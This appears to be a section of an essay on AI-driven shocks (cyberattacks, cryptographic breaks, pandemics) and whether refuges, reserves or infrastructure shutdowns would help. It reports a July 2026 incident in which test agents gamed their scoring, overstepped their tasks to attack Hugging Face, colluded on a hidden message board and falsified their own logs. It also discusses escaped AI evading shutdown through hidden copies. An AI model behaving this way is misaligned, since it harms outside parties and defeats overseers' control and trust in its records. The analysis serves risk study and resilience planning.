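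### Pandemics, wars and lost jobs

The events of 2026 help little in judging three of these cases. A pandemic would not damage power stations, but it could leave them short of trained operators. If a control room needs five of its eight operators to run safely, it has to close when four are ill. The effects could also last much longer than those of a power cut. The World Health Organization kept its COVID-19 emergency in force for more than three years.

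A conflict over AI could start without any intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues suggest that a state could use rapid AI progress to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that this prospect could tempt rivals to strike first or threaten to. A country that believes a rival is six months from being able to disable its defences has a reason to attack that rival's data centres now, and the reason is just as strong if the belief is wrong. Such mistakes are easy to make because outsiders can see little of what happens inside AI laboratories. Chan and colleagues also suggest that AI could make relations between states more stable if it strengthens defence more than attack, or if several countries acquire the same capabilities at about the same time.

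Economic disruption is the slowest of the six, because mass unemployment requires thousands of employers to reorganise. It could still be a shock if governments adapt more slowly than employers do. For example, a country that needs two years to legislate and set up new income support would be unprepared for mass job losses within a year.

### Attacks on computer systems

There is much more evidence about cyberattacks. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* summarises a lecture by Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it in the year to May 2026. The NCSC believes about three quarters of them had links to states. Serious attempts on infrastructure were therefore already common before the autumn.

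At the start of November, Horne warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. The evidence at that point was more of software flaws than of attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that the developers of Linux, which runs much of the internet, had fixed over a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements may refer to slightly different things, but they suggest that attacks can be rising for weeks before the authorities are sure of it.

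The attackers use software that lets an AI model work through a break-in step by step. Its developers built it for authorised security testing, but criminals combine it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC says these tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers reportedly used one in an intrusion at the European Commission in October. But the agency found that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The tools also generate so much activity that defenders can easily detect them, though later versions may be harder to detect.

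The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, reports campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, in several critical infrastructure sectors. "Super intelligence" in the title is US agencies' current term for artificial intelligence and does not mean that the singularity has arrived. An executive order tells them to use it, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The intrusions described run from scouting a target to copying out its data, which is theft rather than sabotage. Widespread outages had hit American services a few weeks earlier, including Microsoft platforms and federal systems, but officials blamed technical faults for most of them.

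Blacking out a country is much harder than stealing data from many organisations, because attackers would have to get from office computers to the equipment that controls pumps and switches, in many places at the same time. Suppose a country's specialists can restore five utilities a week. If attackers disable two a month, each is working again within days, but if they disable 60 in one night, the last is not restored for twelve weeks. AI could therefore turn a manageable problem into a national emergency without any new method of attack, by letting attackers disable many utilities at once.

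AI's hacking skills are improving quickly. On 1 December the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* told all organisations that progress in advanced models had changed their risks. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, it did so because two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by Britain's AI Security Institute, an exercise with no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC's *Cyber chief*, a November announcement, predicts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. If that is right, operators still have time for simpler defences, such as installing updates and taking equipment off the internet, which take much less than two years. Replacing old control systems may take longer.

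### Cryptography as a test case

The threat to cryptography can be examined in more detail because the defence and its timetable are public. Most secure connections begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret. It also lets a phone check that an update came from the manufacturer. The most common methods, RSA and elliptic curves, rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve quickly by any publicly known method. Someone who found a fast method could read private traffic and forge updates. Forged updates are especially dangerous because companies also use updates to send out repairs.

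A large quantum computer could solve both problems. Nobody has built one, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began choosing replacement algorithms in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024. The two main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

AI produced two separate sets of findings about cryptography, which became public within three days of each other. Soghoian (2026) notes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that people have been conflating them.

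| | Anthropic's lattice results | The unpublished discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| When the public learned of them | 30 November 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| What they concern | The new, quantum-resistant methods | Some cryptography now in use, which officials have not named |
| Whether an attack needs a quantum computer | Yes, a large one | Officials have not said |
| Present danger | None, and the US standards remain unbroken | No "immediate and widespread threat", according to US agencies |

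Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm for attacking certain problems about structured lattices, the kind used in the NIST standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that at today's key sizes the algorithm needs vastly more computation than the best attacks already known, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. The algorithm matters because the computation it needs grows "quasi-polynomially" with the size of the problem, *n*. A simple example of such growth is an algorithm that takes 2 to the power (log₂ *n*)² steps. When *n* rises from 1,000 to 2,000, that exponent rises from about 99 to about 120. If the algorithm took 2ⁿ steps, the exponent would double. Larger keys therefore add less protection against quantum attack than cryptographers had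 believed.

CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, and says the important question is whether improvements will make the actual standards easier to break. Other results in the same release strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may have fewer weaknesses for attackers to exploit. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards.

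The other findings caused more alarm. On 2 December the NSA, the US agency that breaks foreign codes and protects classified systems, said in a joint statement with two other US bodies that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on the same day the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant methods. A day later the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that there was a new and valid discovery and said it was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's lattice research, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

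The rest is inference, and Soghoian collects the main clues. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves are both affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, looked at which algorithms the NSA's guidance singles out and inferred that the discovery may be a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves with ordinary computers. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve was "broken". However, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

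These accounts may be compatible, because cryptographers call a method broken as soon as an attack beats its intended level of security, even if nobody could carry the attack out. The best public attacks on a 256-bit curve take about 2¹²⁸ steps, or about 11 trillion years at a billion billion steps a second. At the same speed, an attack that needed 2¹¹⁰ steps would count as a break but would still take 41 million years, while one that needed 2⁸⁰ would take two weeks. The public does not know how many steps an attack based on the discovery would need, or even whether the discovery can be measured this way.

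Anthropic gave its lattice results to outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later. Nobody has said when the AI companies made the other discoveries. For most people who run affected systems, the warning came suddenly, on a single day, and a project that many had expected to spread over a decade became more urgent. No harm is publicly known to have followed.

A replacement already existed, because cryptographers had spent years preparing for quantum computers. According to Whitehouse, quantum-resistant encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic. Preparation for one danger proved useful against another that nobody had predicted, which supports the argument for building backups early. But Anthropic's results concern the same family of mathematics that the replacement relies on, so AI can weaken a backup as well as the system it is meant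 to replace. CIRG therefore recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics, designing systems so that engineers can quickly swap one scheme for another, and standardising more alternatives even if they are less efficient.

Migrating to the new methods is the slow part. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030, and has not changed that date. In the United States, an executive order signed in June requires the most important systems to change how they exchange keys by 2030 and how they sign data by 2031, with everything else to follow by 2035. NIST has since said it will retire the old methods earlier than it had planned. From December 2026, the existing deadlines are about four, five and nine years away. Ordinary users with automatic updates will get the new methods without doing anything, which helps explain the 70 per cent. The remaining systems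 include specialised equipment that may need new hardware.

The preparation time *P* is at least four years for the most important systems, and the warning time *W* is unknown. If a usable attack is ten years away, the current timetable is adequate for most purposes. If it is one year away, important systems will be exposed for about three years. Secrets will be exposed for longer because, according to the NSA, adversaries are already recording encrypted traffic to decrypt later. If a diplomatic message has to stay secret for ten years and is sent by an old method at the end of 2030, it is at risk from anybody who learns to break that method before 2041.

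Secrecy about the discovery probably lengthens *W*, but perhaps not by much. Once people know an attack exists, they have a reason to search for it, and Valsorda's analysis shows how official advice can hint at where to look. Other laboratories will soon have models as capable as the ones that made the discovery. A rushed migration has risks too. Soghoian fears that one done without years of planning and testing could take down important systems, and cites a recent outage at the US Federal Aviation Administration as an example of the havoc network changes can cause.

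Cryptography thus comes close to meeting the definition of a shock, and falls short mainly because people started work on the defence ten years earlier. If the same discovery had been made in 2015, been public from the first day and required few resources to use, there would have been no standard replacement to switch to.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The closest thing to AI acting outside human control happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, and some had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. On the evening of 8 July, an agent set up an unauthorised message board, which more than 50 others found within a few hours. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly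 700 agents were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents used the board in all, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

The agents were trying to pass their tests. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents broke into another company, apparently mainly to learn how the scoring system worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Many of the agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but joined in anyway.

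Less than three days passed between the first message and a mass attack, which is less time than most organisations need to investigate a problem, let alone agree on a response. The agents divided up work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and in about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, they had succeeded in places on a small scale. That makes the next incident harder to detect. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get.

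METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and agreed that OpenAI could remove confidential details. They did not examine a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR does not know why so many ended then, so the episode is poor evidence that people can deliberately stop such an attack. But the attack was not a full loss of control, which requires regaining control to be extremely costly or impossible. The agents depended on computers that OpenAI was paying for, and stopped when their runs did. Chan and colleagues worry that more capable systems could keep running outside their operators' infrastructure, in networks that are hard to remove. That would require AI to get much better at obtaining computing power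 and surviving attempts to shut it down.

### From incident to catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish four steps that a catastrophe requires: something goes wrong, the damage spreads, the safeguards fail, and people lose the ability to recover. They argue that evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole sequence.

The July attack got furthest along this sequence. A flawed test led to misbehaviour, which spread to hundreds of agents and then to a second company, and the isolation that should have prevented it failed. The reported harm was to private information and computer systems, and no essential service stopped. In the autumn cyberattacks, safeguards were often missing rather than defeated, since ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The cryptographic discoveries have not led to any known attack. None of these events came close to removing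 people's ability to recover.

The events of 2026 bear on the fallback argument because they show that AI can create urgent problems within days or weeks. They also happened before any confirmed intelligence explosion, so the danger can arise without one. In the earlier formula, *s* stands for the chance that acceleration causes harm that is both sudden and severe. These events make sudden harm more believable but add little evidence that it would be severe enough to threaten a civilisation. An incident in which operators could not restore power or water for weeks, or noticed a dangerous system and could not stop it, would be much stronger evidence.

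## Would a fallback survive such a shock, and would it matter?

Suppose a shock arrives that is far worse than anything in 2026, and somebody has built a refuge in time. The refuge might still be useless. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, treats building one as a bet that three things will be true:

1. A global catastrophe occurs.
2. The people in the refuge survive it.
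3. They have advantages that let them help civilisation recover when the people outside could not do so alone.

If any of the three fails, there is no special case for the refuge. If a war left 200 people alive in a bunker and 500 million elsewhere, the bunker would have saved 200 lives at great expense, and the other survivors would probably have rebuilt without it. Beckstead accepts that refuges would cost a lot per life saved. Their appeal depends on the future generations who would never exist if humanity died out, so a refuge has to affect whether civilisation recovers at all.

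### Refuges that already exist

The third condition is hard to meet because many people already live or work in places that could serve as refuges. Beckstead reports that Switzerland has about 300,000 communal bunkers, with food for four and a half months and, by one count, room for a million more people than live in the country. The United States spent billions of dollars during the Cold War on bunkers for its government. Radius Engineering, a private builder, estimated that 10,000 people had access to its shelters. Another builder, Vivos, planned shelters for 6,000 people, with a year's food and a store of sperm and eggs.

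The US Navy had 59 nuclear submarines in 2014, which typically carried more than 100 people and could stay underwater for over 90 days. There are also more than 100 "largely uncontacted" peoples, who avoid outsiders and know how to live without modern technology. Beckstead thinks any catastrophe mild enough for a refuge to withstand would be very unlikely to kill all of these people at once.

These accidental refuges have weaknesses. Officials might not reach a bunker in time after a missile launch, and submarine crews have been overwhelmingly male. Isolated peoples might survive but never rebuild an industrial society. Beckstead cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who argued that industrial civilisation depended on particular European habits in science and business and might otherwise never have arisen.

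Small changes could remove some of the weaknesses. In *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, Turchin and Green suggest adding more women, seeds, books and survival equipment to existing submarines, at a rough cost of $1 million to $100 million. They also calculate that if the navy replaced the 24 missiles on an Ohio-class submarine with an equal weight of supplies (1,416 tonnes), the crew of 155 would have enough for five years at 5 kilograms per person per day. They think that is also about the longest a submarine could go without an overhaul in port.

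### Which catastrophes leave room for a refuge

Beckstead considered which of the catastrophes proposed by other writers could satisfy the second and third conditions. Some are "overkill", meaning that they would destroy the refuge too. He puts runaway AI in this group, alongside alien invasion and self-replicating nanomachines that consume the living world. He argues the AI case in one sentence, saying that such powerful hostile forces "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors".

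Other catastrophes are "underkill", because they leave enough people and resources for recovery without a refuge. Earthquakes are an example, since rock breaks before it can store enough energy for one much above magnitude 9.6. The Chilean earthquake of 1960 reached about that size without endangering civilisation. A third group, including climate change and nearby supernovae, damages the environment for so long that people leaving a refuge would face the same problem as everyone else.

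Refuges would matter most if their occupants were the only people left. Beckstead found just two proposed catastrophes that might cause this. One is a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting radioactive cobalt. Nobody is publicly known to have built one, and spreading the cobalt evenly enough to kill everyone would be difficult. The other is a pandemic engineered to cause extinction, which would also have to reach isolated peoples, perhaps through animals or from aircraft. Ordinary nuclear war does not qualify. A 1979 US government report estimated that an all-out exchange would kill between 35 and 77 per cent of Americans within thirty days, and a smaller share of Russians.

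A nuclear war, an asteroid impact or a huge volcanic eruption could still cause a global food crisis by filling the air with dust or soot that blocks sunlight. A refuge's stores would add almost nothing to the world's grain, livestock and fish, but they might matter because of how people share food. If 100 million survivors have enough to keep 10 million alive until the next harvest, and they divide it equally, everyone starves. A secret refuge could avoid this by not sharing its food, but so could an armed gang that seized a grain store. Extinction may also be very unlikely in such a crisis, since humans survived the Toba supervolcano's eruption about 74,000 years ago.

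The remaining category is social collapse, in which many people survive but trade, industry and government do not. Beckstead thinks it extremely likely that more than one person in 10,000 would survive, or over 800,000 people today. They would include plenty of farmers and hunters, and most of the world's buildings and tools would remain. Groups that already have food, tools and skills in one place and are used to working together would be scarcer, and a refuge could provide one. He considers isolation and coordination the most promising benefits of refuges, but still finds it "somewhat doubtful" that they would be crucial.

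Turchin and Green reply that Beckstead underestimates engineered pandemics and radioactive contamination, which new technology could make much more likely within twenty years. Their reply is stronger now than when they made it in 2017, because AI may speed up the design of pathogens more than the manufacture of vaccines. A pandemic is also the catastrophe for which refuges have the best record. Turchin and Green report in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* that New Caledonia and American Samoa had no deaths from the 1918 influenza because they enforced quarantine.

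A refuge against disease need not be small or remote. The Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) reports on a study by the geographers Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams, who consider China and Western Australia successful refuges during the first two years of COVID-19. But COVID-19 was far milder than a pathogen designed to get past border controls would be. RAND's *Physical Approaches to Civilian Defense* (2025) examines three worse cases: a pathogen that spreads very fast, one that spreads before symptoms appear, and one that multiplies in the environment. It assesses the cost of protecting the workers who keep critical functions going with respirators, air cleaning and "safe zone" structures. A refuge for these workers is more likely to meet Beckstead's third condition than a hidden bunker is, because the people outside depend on its occupants from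 the first day.

### Who can resist the disaster?

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier explained why refuges suit some catastrophes and not others. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, starts from the observation that very large disasters are less rare than people might expect. For many kinds, the chance that an event's severity exceeds some level *s* is proportional to

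*s*^(−α)

where α (alpha) is a constant for that kind of disaster. For deaths in war α is about 0.41, so wars ten times as deadly are only about 2.6 times rarer. If the pattern continues beyond the recorded cases, most expected deaths come from the few largest wars.

The pattern must eventually break down, because a war cannot kill more people than exist. Hanson compared two ways in which this could happen. Let *T* be the world's population and *S* the number of deaths that the pattern would imply if there were no such limit. If everyone is about equally vulnerable, the actual number of deaths, *D*, equals *S* until *S* reaches *T*, and from then on nobody survives. If some people can resist much better than others, deaths might instead follow

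1/*D* = 1/*S* + 1/*T*

An event with *S* equal to *T* then kills half the population, and one nine times as severe leaves a tenth alive. To leave fewer than 100 people out of 8 billion, an event would have to be about 80 million times as severe as the one that kills half.

Hanson assumed that humanity would need at least 100 people living close together to recover, partly because groups of about 70 seem to have founded the populations of Polynesia and the Americas. If everyone is equally vulnerable, Hanson's analysis puts the yearly chance of an event that kills everyone at about one in a thousand. If vulnerability varies, it puts the chance of an event that leaves fewer than 100 people at one in 500,000. Hanson called the analysis "very crude", and no war has come near the level of severity at which the two estimates differ.

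If people are almost equally vulnerable to a disaster, it kills either some of them or everyone, and almost never leaves a population close to the minimum needed for recovery. Hanson therefore saw little point in building refuges against such disasters and recommended preventing them instead. Where resistance varies, a catastrophe could leave either 60 or 150 people in one place, and a refuge might provide the extra survivors.

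A hundred people in a refuge could not run an industrial society, so their machines would soon break and most of their books would be useless. Hanson therefore suggested filling refuges with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, whose descendants might return to today's level of development within 20,000 years. Beckstead objected that if many people outside survived too, they would include far more hunters and farmers than any refuge could hold.

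Hanson wrote about wars, plagues and earthquakes, and his reasoning only partly applies to AI. A virus released with AI's help spreads by contact, so people on a remote island are less likely to catch it than people in a city. A hostile superintelligence, however, could choose its targets. If it can find and destroy one well-defended shelter, it can probably destroy others, and remoteness would then at most delay the harm. This is close to Hanson's case in which everyone is equally vulnerable and refuges do little good.

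### Isolation from an intelligent enemy

Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, are more optimistic than Beckstead about refuges, provided they are well designed. Their ideal is "surface-independence", or complete isolation from the Earth's surface, whether underground, underwater or in space. This protects the occupants from both the catastrophe and desperate survivors outside. Such a refuge has to produce or store its own food, and Baum and his colleagues suggest making some of it by chemical synthesis, which uses less energy than growing plants. An underground refuge must also pipe its waste heat into rock, groundwater or ice, or it would gradually become too hot to live in.

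They recommend that people live in the refuge continuously, because nobody can predict when a catastrophe will come. This suits AI shocks especially well, because an occupied refuge would work without warning, even if a takeoff lasted only Vinge's hundred hours.

Their other recommendations are less reliable against an AI that is looking for people. Secrecy can hide a refuge from hungry neighbours, but an AI with access to satellite images, building contracts and supply orders might find it easily, and the refuge's waste heat could reveal its location. Baum and colleagues also want the occupants to monitor the outside world so that they know when to leave, but a hostile AI could send a false radio message announcing that the danger has passed.

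Mars would offer the most extreme isolation. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) reports that in 2012 Elon Musk told Demis Hassabis that rockets to Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats, since superintelligent machines might decide to dispose of people. Soon afterwards Musk invested $5 million in DeepMind, Hassabis's company, to monitor its work.

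The *New York Times* gave a slightly different version, quoted by Gizmodo, in which Hassabis replied that the plan would work so long as superintelligent machines "didn't follow and destroy humanity on Mars, too". His reply makes the same point as Beckstead's overkill objection. Distance protects people from fallout and disease, but a Mars colony would need software and spare parts from Earth for decades, and a radio signal carrying a hostile program could reach it in under half an hour.

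Musk does not seem to have settled on one answer. In 2023, worried that AI was advancing quickly, he told Isaacson that getting to Mars was "now far more pressing". According to the investor Peter Thiel, Musk had come to believe by 2024 that AI and the US government would both follow people there (UnHerd, 2025). Yet Fortune (2026) still described Mars as Musk's insurance policy for humanity. These positions are consistent if Mars is meant to protect against asteroids and wars but not superintelligence, though AI is then no extra reason to go.

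### Is AI always overkill?

Beckstead's classification assumes that a runaway AI could find and kill everyone, and would choose to. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes how he and two colleagues tested the first half of that assumption by looking for ways an AI could cause extinction through nuclear weapons, disease or climate change. They concluded that even detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would most likely leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive.

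They did find two plausible routes to extinction. An AI could spread a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 per cent lethality, or secretly arrange the production of a few hundred million tonnes of extremely powerful greenhouse gases. It would also need to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade and deceive people into helping, and keep running after society collapsed. The main obstacle to the pathogens would be communities that isolated themselves. A refuge is such a community, already isolated when the attack begins, so refuges look more useful in this analysis than in Beckstead's.

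The Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with threats to human survival, replied that an AI in permanent control could take billions of years to kill the remaining survivors, or make some people kill others. This objection is serious because it adds a time limit to Beckstead's second condition. Five years of supplies are enough for a pandemic that ends in three, but they only delay the deaths of people hiding from an AI that is still in control in year six.

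Some AI disasters might end on their own. Turchin and Green agree that a malicious superintelligence is always overkill, but they also describe a computer virus with elements of AI that turns military drones, household robots and self-driving cars against people. These machines would eventually run out of fuel and ammunition, and people on a submarine or an island without robots could outlast them. Turchin and Green also suggest that a hostile AI might decide that hunting small remote groups would take too many resources while those groups posed no threat, though it might later decide otherwise. Such groups could survive and still fail Beckstead's third condition, because they would become worth hunting if they began to rebuild an industrial civilisation.

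### Sutskever's bunker

The best-known proposal for a bunker from inside an AI company was meant as protection against people. At a meeting in the summer of 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues that "we're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can reason roughly as well as people can). One researcher recalled the exchange, and two others who were present confirmed that Sutskever had mentioned a bunker. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI's Top Scientist Wanted to "Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI"* reports these details, which come from the journalist Karen Hao.

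Sutskever said the bunker would protect the scientists who had built the technology, because governments would intensely desire something so powerful (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025, *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*). Going inside would be optional. His remark is therefore poor evidence that a leading researcher expected a bunker to withstand a hostile AI. It is more relevant to the danger of conflict over an AI lead, in which a bunker could save its occupants. It is doubtful that the bunker would also help civilisation recover, because a raid on one company, or even a conventional war, would leave most of the world intact.

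The table sorts the six kinds of shock that AI might cause into Beckstead's categories. Where each shock is placed is a judgement, because his list of catastrophes includes AI only as a runaway hostile force.

| Shock | Where it probably falls | When a refuge might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Mass cyberattack on infrastructure | Underkill | If a very long outage caused social collapse |
| Break in common cryptography | Underkill | Hardly ever |
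| Engineered pandemic | Between underkill and overkill | If it killed nearly everyone outside isolated places |
| Conflict over an AI lead | Usually underkill | If it led to nuclear war and famine |
| AI outside human control | Overkill if the AI is powerful and hunts survivors, otherwise mostly underkill | If the attack burned out before the supplies did |
| Abrupt economic disruption | Underkill | Hardly ever |

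Three of the six shocks are too mild in almost any version for a refuge to matter, and the one people fear most is probably too severe for a refuge to survive. An engineered pandemic is the clearest example of a shock that a refuge could survive and where it could make a difference. Biosecurity specialists worried about engineered pandemics long before they worried about AI.

### Multiplying the chances

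Beckstead's three conditions lead to a version of the earlier formula for refuges alone. He gives no probabilities, so the figures are again purely illustrative. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a major AI shock and a 20 per cent chance that such a shock falls between underkill and overkill. Suppose also that the people in the refuge have a 50 per cent chance of surviving a shock in that range, and that if they do, there is a 10 per cent chance that the refuge proves decisive for recovery. The chance that the refuge saves civilisation is then

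0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.001

or 0.1 per cent. The next table changes one figure at a time.

| Change | Chance that the refuge saves civilisation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 per cent |
| The people inside are certain to survive | 0.2 per cent |
| Half of all shocks fall between underkill and overkill | 0.25 per cent |
| 3 per cent of shocks fall between them | 0.015 per cent |
| No shocks fall between them | 0 |
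| The refuge has a 1 per cent chance of proving decisive | 0.01 per cent |

Better engineering can change the result only a little. Even a perfect bunker would only double the original figure, which was based on the people inside having an even chance of survival. The chance of a major shock is very uncertain, but that chance affects the value of preventing shocks as much as the value of surviving them.

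For AI, the disagreement comes mainly from different estimates of the second figure, the share of shocks that fall between underkill and overkill. Someone who pictures a superintelligence hunting down survivors will put it at or near zero, while someone who pictures criminals or a hostile state releasing an AI-designed virus might put it at a half. They could agree about the speed of takeoff and the total risk and still disagree about whether to build a refuge.

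The 3 per cent in the table is Turchin and Green's estimate for asteroids. For every asteroid about 100 kilometres across, there are roughly 30 of 10 kilometres and 900 of 1 kilometre. Turchin and Green think submarines would make the difference only for the 10-kilometre asteroids, which are about 3 per cent of the total. Nobody has a comparable record for AI shocks, and there is no reason to expect the same proportions. Asteroids are rarely too large for a refuge to withstand, but an AI might keep growing more capable after its first attack.

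Beckstead's doubts about pandemics and famines concern the last figure instead, because he expects so many other people to survive. That figure is linked to the second and third. If a pandemic killed a third of humanity, the people in a refuge would almost certainly survive, but their survival would almost certainly not matter. A pandemic that killed all but a few thousand people could make them decisive, but it would also be far more likely to get inside the refuge. Multiplying averages ignores this link, so a better estimate would work through each level of severity separately.

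The calculation also counts only the recovery of civilisation. A power cut lasting months is underkill by Beckstead's standard, but it could still kill a great many people. Backup food and power could save some of them, even though a sealed bunker would not affect whether humanity recovered.

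## What backup would be needed if infrastructure failed or had to be shut down?

Reserves of food, water, medicine and power would help whether an attacker broke the normal systems or a government switched them off. The reserves do not need to be hidden to be useful, whereas a bunker protects people from a hostile AI only if the AI cannot find or reach them.

A government might have to shut down infrastructure to stop an AI that had escaped human control. Ross Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, makes this case in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. An escaped AI would need data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots, so people could stop it by cutting off some of these. But hospitals and food suppliers need much of the same infrastructure. Leaders who expect a shutdown to kill large numbers of their own citizens will hesitate, possibly until it is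 too late. Backup supplies would make a shutdown easier to order, and so reduce the danger from AI even if nobody had worked out how to make AI safe.

### The social cost of a shutdown

Gruetzemacher sorts incidents into three classes according to how drastic a shutdown they justify.

| Class | What the authorities shut down | Likely cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Small, though the incident itself may do serious damage |
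| 1 | Groups of data centres, parts of the network, robots | Severe disruption to supply chains if it lasts for days |
| 2 | Power and production over wide areas | Billions of people could lose medical care, food or water |

Gruetzemacher admits that the boundaries are vague. The proposed rule is that authorities should order a given class of shutdown once the damage from the incident roughly equals the damage the shutdown would do. Anything that makes a shutdown less harmful therefore justifies ordering it sooner.

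The argument about hesitant leaders applies only when an AI is deliberately resisting control. Some losses of control would be accidents, in which many AI systems interact too fast for people to follow. Automatic circuit breakers could stop these without a leader's decision, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too quickly. An AI that resists is harder to deal with, because it might start up again from hidden copies if people restored the network too early. They would have to keep the shutdown in place until they were sure they had removed the threat, and nobody could know in advance whether that would take a week or a year.

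Gruetzemacher wants governments to invest in two forms of resilience. The first preserves people's ability to regain control, and is closer to prevention than to a fallback. For example, engineers could design robots that stop working unless people regularly reauthorise them, and make sure that staff can always shut down a power station by hand. The second is a fallback that limits the harm from a shutdown, with reserves of food and medicine and spare power capacity.

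### Would leaders order it, and would it work?

A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *q* the chance that a shutdown would stop the AI, *H* the number of people the AI would otherwise kill, and *C* the number the shutdown would kill. Counting only lives, a shutdown is worth ordering if

*p* × *q* × *H* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* ÷ (*q* × *H*).

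Suppose, using invented figures, that the AI would kill 10 million people. A shutdown would kill 2 million without backup and 200,000 with it. The table shows how likely it must be that the alarm is real before a shutdown is justified.

| Chance that the shutdown works | Without backup | With backup |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 40 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 15 per cent | Never worth ordering | 13 per cent |
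| 1 per cent | Never worth ordering | Never worth ordering |

Backup makes a great difference in the first two rows and none in the last. It also makes unnecessary shutdowns more likely. A leader who followed the top row with backup would order a shutdown on a 5 per cent chance that the alarm was real. Nineteen out of twenty such shutdowns would be unnecessary, each would kill 200,000 people, and few governments could order a second one.

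If the AI would kill all 8 billion people, a shutdown that works half the time is expected to save more lives than it takes, even without backup, as long as there is more than a 1 in 2,000 chance that the alarm is real. A leader who decided purely on expected deaths would then hardly need the backup to choose a shutdown. Gruetzemacher's argument assumes that human leaders are unlikely to sacrifice 2 million people on odds of 1 in 2,000. That seems a fair assumption, but nobody has tested how much a food reserve would change their minds.

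The framework deliberately leaves out how people would detect an escaped AI and confirm that the alarm was real. This is a serious gap because a Class 2 shutdown requires very strong evidence, which Gruetzemacher concedes may not come quickly. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 developed in less than three days. Backup lets leaders act on weaker evidence, but they still need to get some evidence in time.

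The shutdown might also fail. A capable AI could have spread to home computers or to other countries, and switching off all the world's networks would be extremely difficult. A country that acted alone would suffer the full harm of its shutdown while the AI kept running elsewhere. Cutting off electricity would black out most homes immediately, but large data centres usually have their own generators, which would keep them running until the fuel ran out. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the institutions and infrastructure used to control AI may also be needed for recovery, so a shutdown could cut off the people trying to end the emergency.

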